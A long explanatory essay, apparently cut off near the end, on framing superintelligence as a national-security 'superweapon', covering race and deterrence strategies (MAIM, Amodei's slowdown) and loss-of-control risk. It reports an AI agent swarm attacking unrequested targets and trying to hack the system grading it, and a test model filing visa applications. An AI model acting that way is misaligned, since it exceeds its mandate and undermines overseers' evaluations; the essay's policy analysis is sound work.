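# Superintelligence as a "superweapon": the national-security framing of advanced AI

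## What the superweapon claim says and who makes it

The superweapon claim is that superintelligence would give the state that controls it a decisive advantage over every other state, including states with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. That paper and *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, June 2024) are the two texts most closely tied to the claim. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher. *Situational Awareness* urged the United States to reach superintelligence first. *Superintelligence Strategy* starts from much the same premise but reaches a nearly opposite conclusion, in which rivals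 deter each other's bids for dominance by threatening sabotage.

Both texts treat AI as a matter of national security before anything else. Other people have compared AI to electricity, the printing press or ordinary software, but Hendrycks and colleagues think those comparisons miss the danger. They prefer to compare it to nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which can add to a nation's power and also kill on a mass scale. The comparison affects policy because a government that thinks of AI as uranium rather than electricity will worry about who else has it instead of its supply and price.

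### A weapon, or a source of weapons

The word "superweapon" conflates AI used as a weapon, such as software that steers a drone swarm or breaks into a power grid, with AI used to develop weapons, such as a system whose research leads to better sensors, interceptors or explosives. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly mean the second. They write that superintelligence is "a way to fast-track all future military innovation", and that a nation that alone possessed it might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs. But their list of possible superweapons also includes a cyberweapon in which AI is part of the weapon itself.

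A hacking system can do damage the day its owner switches it on, whereas a state that uses AI to design weapons must still test, manufacture and deploy them, and rivals may notice. But the idea of AI as inventor is much harder to refute. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for "unknown unknowns", weapons nobody can yet foresee, so showing that every weapon on their list would fail would not refute the claim.

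The claim also depends on the state controlling its superintelligence, a condition that summaries tend to drop. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state threatens its peers' survival if it succeeds in "producing and controlling" a highly capable AI. If it loses control of the system, meaning that the AI acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it, then every state is in danger, including the one that built it. Whether anyone could control a superintelligence is an open technical question.

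A state might also pull far ahead without any new weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this separately, as a shift in the basis of economic power. Population and wealth used to limit a country's influence. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country can turn capital into labor by buying chips, and its strength comes to depend on the quality of its AI systems and the number of chips it has to run them. The superweapon claim does not need this economic argument, but the two support each other, since building weapons takes money and labor.

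### The nuclear background

The rest of the argument draws on Cold War history. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to build an atomic bomb before Germany could, cost 0.4% of US GDP by Hendrycks and colleagues' figure. It succeeded in 1945, and the United States had the only nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. The prospect of a rival catching up or getting ahead led people to consider things they would otherwise have rejected. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The superpowers eventually reached a standoff. Each built forces that could survive a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Countries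 usually achieve this by spreading warheads over a "triad" of submarines, land-based missiles and bombers, so that no single attack can destroy them all. When both sides have a second-strike capability, neither can start a nuclear war without being ruined by it, a condition called mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

To make its owner dominant, a superweapon has to do more than win a conventional war, because a loser with a few surviving nuclear-armed submarines can still destroy the winner's cities.

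### Two tiers of advantage

Hendrycks and colleagues build this bar into their definitions by splitting the possible advantage in two.

*Subnuclear dominance* lets a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence goes on working. Their examples are:

- a cyberweapon that could suddenly and comprehensively destroy a country's critical infrastructure;
- "exotic" EMP devices, which disable electronics with a pulse of electromagnetic energy;
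- next-generation drones.

*Strategic monopoly* upends the nuclear balance itself and leaves rivals subject to one state's will. The examples here all attack some part of a second strike:

- a "transparent ocean", in which new ways of sensing reveal where nuclear submarines are;
- AI that pinpoints every hardened mobile missile launcher on land;
- a "fog of war machine", which generates deceptions elaborate enough that a rival can no longer tell what is happening or what its enemy intends;
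- a missile defense good enough to stop whatever the victim manages to launch back.

The first two would find the victim's weapons before they are fired, and the missile shield would intercept them after launch. The deception machine would deceive the people who decide whether to fire. A state would presumably combine them, since a shield that stops only some missiles is worth much more if most of the missiles are already gone. The case for strategic monopoly depends far more than the case for subnuclear dominance on whether any of this is physically and practically achievable.

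Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the consequences of a strategic monopoly could extend well beyond the battlefield. A state that held one could reshape world affairs on its own terms, and AI-driven surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable at home. Their language is conditional throughout: AI "could" discover superweapons, and these "may" grant such advantages.

Strategic monopoly resembles an older idea, the "decisive strategic advantage" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Subnuclear dominance falls short of that, because a nuclear-armed rival could still refuse the demands that mattered most to it. Hendrycks and colleagues have a state holding the advantage, while Bostrom's holder could also be a company, a small project or the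 AI itself, acting on goals its makers never intended. Someone could therefore accept Bostrom's account of decisive advantages and still conclude that no government will ever have one.

### How a short lead could become a long one

The usual explanation for why being first would matter so much is that AI can speed up the development of AI. In most technologies, the runner-up arrives a year or two later and the leader's advantage fades. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that a machine with human capabilities would soon outstrip people, and the mathematician I. J. Good later described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine redesigns itself in rapid cycles. Hendrycks and colleagues use the more modest term *intelligence recursion* for fully autonomous AI research, in which a population of AI systems designs the next generation. They distinguish this from human researchers working with AI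 help and from the older picture of a single program editing its own code.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer with an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. If the developer ran 10,000 copies, together they would work at the pace of a million human researchers, around the clock. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that this would speed up overall progress only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. The much lower figure leaves ample room for limits that more researchers cannot remove, such as the supply of chips for experiments.

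Suppose one country is a year ahead of its rival when its recursion starts. Twelve months later it has made ten years of progress at the old rate and its rival has made one, so its lead has grown from one year of progress to ten. If the rival then starts its own recursion, it is only twelve months behind by the calendar, but in those months the leader has done a decade of research, some of which may have gone into weapons. This calculation assumes that the rival cannot steal the leader's system or interfere with it, and that the tenfold pace lasts. It also counts progress in AI, which may not carry over to submarines and missile interceptors at the same rate.

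Hendrycks and colleagues think a recursion could produce a strategic monopoly if it ran fast enough to reach superintelligence. They think a slower one might still outpace rivals and give the first mover an advantage that could last for years or indefinitely. They also think that losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people start a recursion at full speed. This is a problem for anyone who wants to win the race, because the fastest route to a monopoly is also the one on which its builders are most likely to lose control.

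### Who has taken up the claim

Claims about AI and national power have become common in Washington, and many sound alike but differ considerably in strength. Some people mean only that leadership in AI matters for defense, as leadership in aircraft or semiconductors does. Others put AI on a level with nuclear weapons. The strongest claim, the superweapon claim, is that whoever reaches superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues endorse the comparison with nuclear weapons, since they expect AI to be at least as pivotal for national security as earlier weapons of mass destruction. They treat dominance by the first mover as a serious possibility.

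The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the nuclear comparison in November 2024. Its annual report recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission described AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which effectively means superintelligence. It called for multiyear contracts for AI and data center companies, and for the top priority rating in defense procurement for what those companies need to buy. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the proposal more luridly, as a compound in the American desert with the stated goal of a strategic monopoly, which reads a good deal into the recommendation. The recommendation asks for American leadership and does not spell out what the country would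 do to others once it had won. Still, calling for a Manhattan Project suggests that the Commission considered coming second intolerable.

The Trump administration's policy documents use the word "dominance", but they do not predict that AI will let one state dominate others, as the superweapon claim does. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, contains more than 90 federal policy actions and describes a race for global dominance in AI, which is a market position or a technical lead. According to the plan, the winner will have the power to set technical standards and will gain broad economic and military benefits. In the White House's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump wrote that AI leadership would promote national and economic security and "dominance across many domains". A June 2026 order on cybersecurity,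 in the Federal Register (2026), pairs national security with "global AI dominance".

Trump's Genesis Mission order also invokes the Manhattan Project, but for its urgency rather than the bomb. The order, signed in November 2025, launched a Department of Energy program to speed up science with AI. Its text, in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order: Launching the Genesis Mission*, describes a race for "global technology dominance" and compares the effort with the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition". Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* describes the work as cataloging datasets, finding supercomputers and developing new materials, semiconductors and energy technologies.

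In September 2026 Innocent (2026), in *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*, reported that Trump had made the claim in its title. A week later the Pakistani outlet Express News' *سپر انٹیلی جنس کی دوڑ جیتنے والا دنیا پر راج کرے گا* (2026) carried a similar headline, which translates as "the winner of the super intelligence race will rule the world". In December the Russian site Life.ru's *Трамп заявил о превосходстве США над Китаем в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026) reported that he called the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world. Taken at face value, the September remarks are the strongest form of the claim, and they come from the head of a nuclear-armed state. But they are press accounts of a politician's spoken remarks, and they don't explain how winning the race would lead to dominance. Vladimir Putin made a similar claim in 2017, years before ChatGPT existed,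 when he told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Trump has also been inconsistent. In October the Russian state outlet RT's *Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком супер»* (2026) reported him urging that AI not be allowed to become "too super".

Trump's wording can also mislead readers. On September 22, 2026, he told the United Nations that US documents would now call AI "super intelligence", and he promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for the military news site Defense One, contrasted the new label with the phrase's original meaning. A week after the speech, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). A reader who knew only the order's title might think that the US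 government had announced the arrival of superintelligence, or at least adopted a policy of building it.

The order does neither. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. That definition includes spam filters. Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name*, likewise calls the immediate change linguistic. So the order doesn't commit the government to any view of how AI vastly better than humans would affect the balance of power.

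This could change, because the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence, which made the draft due in late November. The News International's *Trump draws a crucial line between 'artificial intelligence' and 'super intelligence'* (2026) reported Trump saying in early October that the White House was considering how to distinguish artificial intelligence from super intelligence. A definition that reserved the term for the most capable systems would bring official usage closer to that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Until then, "super intelligence" may just mean AI in American documents from late September 2026 onward, and in Trump's line about who will rule the world.

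The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, has a similarly grand name but a more ordinary job. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members that the Associated Press named in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton…* (2026) are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. Putting the intelligence chief in charge treats AI as a security matter. But Trump explained the Force's purpose by saying that America should continue to lead the world in something that many people call bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet. He was comparing AI with economic changes and did not mention nuclear weapons.

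The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) describes its work so far. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and the Force's leaders told the companies that they would not tolerate late notification. At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cyber threats, including those to critical infrastructure, biological dangers and other dual-use technology, and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules. The Force's first case also concerned control, after a test model at the AI company Anthropic submitted visa applications.

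## Two strategies built on the claim: win the race or deter it

If the first state to control superintelligence can dominate the rest, a government can try to be that state or try to make sure no state is. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win, while Hendrycks and colleagues want the great powers to hold one another back. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has more recently argued for keeping the American lead but using some of it to improve safety.

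### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give a country the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than any human and working day and night. If the country set them to work on weapons, he expects a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that speed, the twentieth century's shift from horses and trenches to tank armies would take a couple of years, and supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles would follow a couple of years later. He expects robots to run the factories too, and thinks economic growth of tens of percent a year is plausible, which would let the leading country win on quantity as well as quality.

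His evidence that such a lead would decide a war is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the US-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. By Aschenbrenner's figures, 292 coalition soldiers died, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights, none of them exotic, and he puts its technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He thinks that with superintelligence doing the research, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

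But the coalition's advantage came from equipment it had already built and trained with. A lead in AI research at first provides only better designs, and Aschenbrenner admits that unknown frictions could slow things down. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War is evidence, at most, that a technological lead can bring dominance in non-nuclear war. Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence would also defeat nuclear deterrents, but that requires a separate argument about submarines, missile launchers and interceptors.

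Writing in 2024, he thought China could catch up with the United States by outbuilding it and stealing its algorithms. He expected power to limit the largest training clusters more than chips would, and in a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. He also judged security at American labs so poor that China could easily steal the key ideas, or even the finished model. With a stolen model, China could start its own intelligence recursion and, by taking fewer precautions, finish first. He therefore considers securing the labs the most urgent part of his program.

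Aschenbrenner argues that hoping for a safety treaty with China to slow AI development is fanciful because breaking out of one would be too easy. He contrasts such a treaty with the arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. A government that secretly built more would have gained little, since the other side could still retaliate. Under an AI treaty, if a few months' lead were decisive, a state that secretly resumed work could gain everything, so each side would be tempted to cheat first. This is a serious objection, but it assumes that a few months' lead would be decisive and that a government could hide the work.

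Aschenbrenner thinks that without a treaty, safety depends on how far ahead the United States is. With a lead of only two months, it would rush through recursive self-improvement for fear that China would do the same. A two-year lead would let it pause for six months partway through, or shift much of its computing power to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and other adversaries a guarantee of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits if they accepted rules on safety and nonproliferation. He models this deal on the nuclear bargain, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a nonproliferation regime.

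This deal would require China to rely on a promise that nobody could enforce once the United States had its decisive advantage. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything America could say beforehand that would bind it afterward. One idea is to train the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without that safeguard. Delaney suspects that Washington would be reluctant to accept such a strict constraint.

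### Amodei's case for slowing down within the lead

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, an early form of the recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their performance. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

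Amodei proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to on its own.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

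Training would continue throughout. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment.

Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, according to Bauschard (2026) in *The Race to What?*. Otherwise, those projects could pull ahead and be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. This is a version of the superweapon premise, though drones would fall under subnuclear dominance. To protect the American lead, Amodei also asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

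Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the United States had about ten times China's computing power, and equated that with a lead of one to two years. If that is right, Amodei's extra year or two would use up most or all of the lead. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks even an extra year or two would be far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires a deal with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate. The United States would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

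Lifland was answering Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". It did propose legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and it still favored coordination with China alongside export controls. Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how long alignment will take. The United States might solve it within its lead if that takes only another year or two, but no plausible lead is long enough if it takes ten.

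Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry called the warning about Chinese AI in Amodei's September essay "fearmongering". Bauschard raises the more worrying possibility that Beijing might respond to an overwhelming American lead by moving against Taiwan or disrupting the American AI effort while it still could.

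### Why a Manhattan Project would invite attack

Aschenbrenner also sees this danger. He concedes in a footnote to *Situational Awareness* that states will have a big incentive to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before the enemy's advantage becomes permanent. He treats this as one of the hazards of the race, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues build their whole strategy on it. In an appendix, they contrast that strategy with Aschenbrenner's "aggressive calls" for monopoly.

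Suppose the United States launched a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, as the US-China Commission recommended. China would be in danger whether or not the Americans kept control of the system, so it would have a reason to stop the project whatever it believed about alignment. So would Russia, which has even less hope of winning the race.

Hendrycks doubts that the project could be kept secure. Its data centers would be easy to find and target. Many researchers at American labs have family in rival countries, and many others would not get a security clearance. Keeping secrets from a determined superpower would take so much time and money that it would hurt American competitiveness, even without hardening data centers against physical attack.

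Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tries to gain a monopoly should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, escalating from espionage to covert disruption to physical strikes on data centers. That expectation is meant to deter states from trying. They modeled the name on mutual assured destruction, but nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened, while sabotage under MAIM is supposed to make the project fail. The threat therefore depends on both whether sabotage can stop a project and whether rivals would dare to attempt it.

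They think the standoff is already taking shape, but that keeping it stable will take deliberate effort:

- States should tell each other in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war.
- They should build AI data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.
- They should let rivals see enough of what happens inside the data centers to know that nobody has begun a bid. AI inspectors could read the code and report only whether it complies, which would protect commercial and military secrets.

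Hendrycks and Aschenbrenner therefore disagree directly about security. Aschenbrenner wants labs that Chinese intelligence cannot penetrate. Hendrycks wants labs secure against terrorists and insiders, but thinks defending them against superpowers is daunting and arguably much less crucial. Under MAIM, such defenses may even be harmful, because a rival that cannot see into a project or disrupt it has only the more violent options left.

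Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to keep competing but give up the attempt at monopoly. It would make advanced chips at home, adopt AI in its military, and keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. Deterrence would then give states time for a slow recursion that they supervise jointly. The slower pace matters as much to Hendrycks and colleagues as the joint supervision, because they regard loss of control as the default result of a recursion at full speed.

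### Would the threat work?

MAIM is a prediction that rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance, and also a recommendation to make that standoff more stable. Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the state doing the deterring:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70% likely).
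2. If so, China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The estimates are one researcher's judgments, but they show how a strategy can be more likely to fail than to work even when no single step is especially implausible. The total may also slightly understate MAIM's chances, because the second claim, as Delaney defines it, requires an actual attack, and China would never need to attack if the threat alone kept the United States from racing.

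Delaney draws on critics at IAPS, the RAND Corporation and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as well as on replies from MAIM's defenders. Much of the dispute concerns whether China would notice the danger in time. It has capable spies, American labs leak information, and a recursion that took months or years would leave time to react. But influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that current methods lead to superintelligence, so China might watch the right projects and still miss the danger. An unexpected algorithmic breakthrough could also surprise it. And a recursion slow enough for everyone to see coming might never give the United States a decisive lead, in which case China would have nothing to preempt. MAIM works best if the recursion is slow enough for China to react but fast enough to give the United States a decisive lead,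 and nobody knows whether it will be.

China would also have to decide when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an April 2025 critique, Wildeford and Delaney point out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that any deterrent needs a clear red line and a credible threat, and finds that MAIM in its current form falls short. The United States could enlarge its data centers and training runs in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Even recursion, the obvious candidate for a red line, is a matter of degree. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that it was starting to happen across the industry, and he described a gradual acceleration with no single starting point.

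One reply is that vague lines can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet it is more careful than it would be if incursions went unpunished. China could also show where its line lay by starting with mild measures and escalating. These are reasonable points, but an ambiguous threat tends to prevent large provocations better than small ones, and a country could approach superintelligence by small steps. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, repeat that no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. According to Delaney, they also say that the nuclear analogy was always loose and that the case for MAIM does not depend on it. That answers the complaint that MAIM is unlike mutual assured destruction, but it leaves unclear when a government should act.

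It is unclear how long sabotage would delay a project. The United States could move its work into hardened underground sites or spread training across many places. But advanced computing is now concentrated in sites that are relatively easy to disrupt, and moving it would take time and money, which might let China catch up. Even a suspicion of tampering could keep the Pentagon from trusting a model with military work. But sabotage destroys equipment more easily than knowledge. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could explain the essential algorithms in an hour's phone call. If so, the algorithms would survive the loss of any number of data centers, and the delay would last about as long as it took to rebuild, unless the two sides used the time to negotiate.

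The last and probably hardest question is whether China would risk war with a nuclear power over AI. Cyberattacks are already routine between the great powers, but physical strikes on another country's civilian AI projects would be far outside current norms. A strike could also be mistaken for a nuclear attack because, as Delaney notes, the United States apparently could not tell whether a Chinese long-range missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead. The threat of physical strikes may therefore not be credible, even though they are the measure most likely to stop a determined project. China might also prefer to steal the American models and follow closely behind, which would spare it from deciding whether to risk war.

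MAIM's defenders can answer that most governments put survival first, and that a state facing permanent subjection would take risks it would refuse today. Strategic thinking can also change quickly. Mutual assured destruction, for example, would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning a decisive advantage, and China might agree to slow its work in exchange for American concessions. But hawks in Washington could treat any concession as weakness, and American officials might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

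Delaney separately considers whether MAIM would be desirable, comparing a war that goes nuclear, a negotiated joint slowdown, and an American race that China does not interrupt. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who is fairly confident about alignment, or strongly opposed to China sharing control of the future, would prefer the race. Either way, Delaney recommends research on verification, the ways states can check what their rivals are doing with AI. Verification would let both sides of a standoff prove that they were complying. It would also weaken Aschenbrenner's main objection to a treaty, that a secret breakout would be easy.

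## The case that the framing fuels an arms race

Aschenbrenner's strategy and MAIM both start from the premise that superintelligence could be decisive. Other writers think that acting on this premise makes the danger worse by creating a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rivals less safe, and the rivals respond in kind. If the United States races because it fears a Chinese superintelligence, China gains a reason to race, or to attack, that it may not have had before.

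### Racing on the racers' own assumptions

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments are rational, understand the stakes and care most about survival. From these assumptions they conclude that a country trying to win the race would have to get past three dangers in turn: war with its rivals, loss of control of its own system, and an extreme concentration of power at home.

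Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman expect a bid for superintelligence to invite attack. They consider three ways the United States might escape one:

- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But then it would not be racing either, and the United States would have no reason to hurry.
- The United States might hide the project. But China could watch its power use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
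- China might hold off because it expected to win. But then the race is close, and the United States lacks the lead it meant to spend on safety.

If rivals can steal the American work by spying, the lead disappears, but preventing the theft gives them more reason to use force.

Like MAIM, this argument depends on China being willing to strike a nuclear power, which it might not dare to do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing but are less sure that it would lead to a deliberate attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over work that looks harmless. But they think an attack would become much more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

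Rendall and colleagues also describe wars that nobody planned. Military AI would leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear state might let machines decide when to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win. A government that believed its deterrent was about to fail might be quick to use it, even if that belief was wrong.

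Katzke and Futerman take no position on the overall odds of losing control of AI. They argue that the racers' premise makes the risk worse, and this is the part of their argument that a racer would find hardest to rebut. A system that could defeat every other military could also defeat its owner's. A decisive advantage also probably requires very fast improvement, since rivals would otherwise catch up or intervene, and fast improvement leaves the least time to work out how to control the system.

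The third danger Katzke and Futerman describe is a domestic coup. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or a security agency, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over China, and could use it to seize power. Aschenbrenner trusts the American constitutional tradition to prevent this. They reply that the system itself would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, as a soldier should refuse an illegal command. Designing such a system takes time and public scrutiny, and a secret race would allow little of either.

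Rendall and colleagues list being overtaken as one of three dangers, alongside war and loss of control. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. They don't think China is racing yet, so an American push could prompt China to start, and China could then win. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a MIRI report, also rates an American national project as high-risk for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule, and rates a standoff like MAIM as high-risk for war. Barnett and Scher, who favor a worldwide halt, based these ratings on their own judgment.

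### What a decisive prize does to caution

A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates why belief in a decisive prize might make governments reckless. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4. Each state that races has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, such as losing control of a superintelligence, in which case both states get −100. If there is no catastrophe, a lone racer wins, and two racers each have an even chance of winning. The winner gets 10 and the loser gets −10.

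If its rival holds back, a state that races can expect 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. This is better than the 4 it would get by also holding back only when *p* is below about 5.5%. If the rival races, the state can't change the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe, so that chance doesn't affect the comparison. Holding back then means a sure loss of 10. Racing carries a chance *p* of losing 100, and otherwise an even chance of winning or losing, worth 0 on average. Racing is therefore better when *p* is below 10%.

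Raising the stakes to 50 and −50, and leaving everything else alone, gives much higher thresholds:

| Winning / losing | Racing pays against a restrained rival | Racing pays against a racing rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / −10 | *p* below 5.5% | *p* below 10% |
| 50 / −50 | *p* below about 31% | *p* below 50% |

With the larger prize and *p* at 30%, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. If both race, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 51%. The states mind catastrophe as much as before, and the only change is that they now believe winning and losing matter more.

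The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the lower threshold, where both states race even though both would be better off if neither did. Between the two thresholds it is a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would. Katzke and Futerman think the real situation is a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint gives each side 10 and mutual racing gives each side 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. They set the lone racer's payoff so low because they have already accounted for the dangers of winning and assume that states want security rather than supremacy. A leader who thinks the dangers are small, or who wants supremacy for its own sake, would set that payoff well above 2, which might make the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

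Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar warning in *Superintelligence Strategy*, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials who couldn't bear to fall behind might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". When Manhattan Project scientists considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton was far less willing to accept such a risk. Katzke and Futerman quote him as preferring "the slavery of the Nazis" to any chance of ending humanity. But according to the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of an interview with him, he set the limit at a chance of about three in a million.

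A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. But Compton's limit applied to a risk that physicists could calculate, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues are guessing how future officials might behave. No government has announced how much risk of losing control it would accept. The chance of losing control of a superintelligence is also a matter of judgment, which makes it easier for someone who badly wants to race to settle on a low number.

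### Who built the story of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the race is largely an American invention. Rendall and colleagues quote him as calling the story that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His claim is about a race for that dominance, so it is compatible with fierce competition over chips, exports and military technology.

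Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, whose author wrote a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, traces the story to 2017. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang bought a full-page newspaper ad telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". Two months later, Schmidt and Wang co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which advises against a bid for monopoly.

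Many of these people stood to gain from the policies they recommended. Aschenbrenner, for example, started a hedge fund shortly after *Situational Awareness* appeared, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. That is a reason to check their claims about China, but it doesn't show that the claims are false. Transformer concedes that some of these people sincerely believe what they say.

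### Whether China is racing

The journalist Derek Thompson often hears people in AI argue that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. He adds in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that many who defend American strategy this way begin by admitting they are not China experts.

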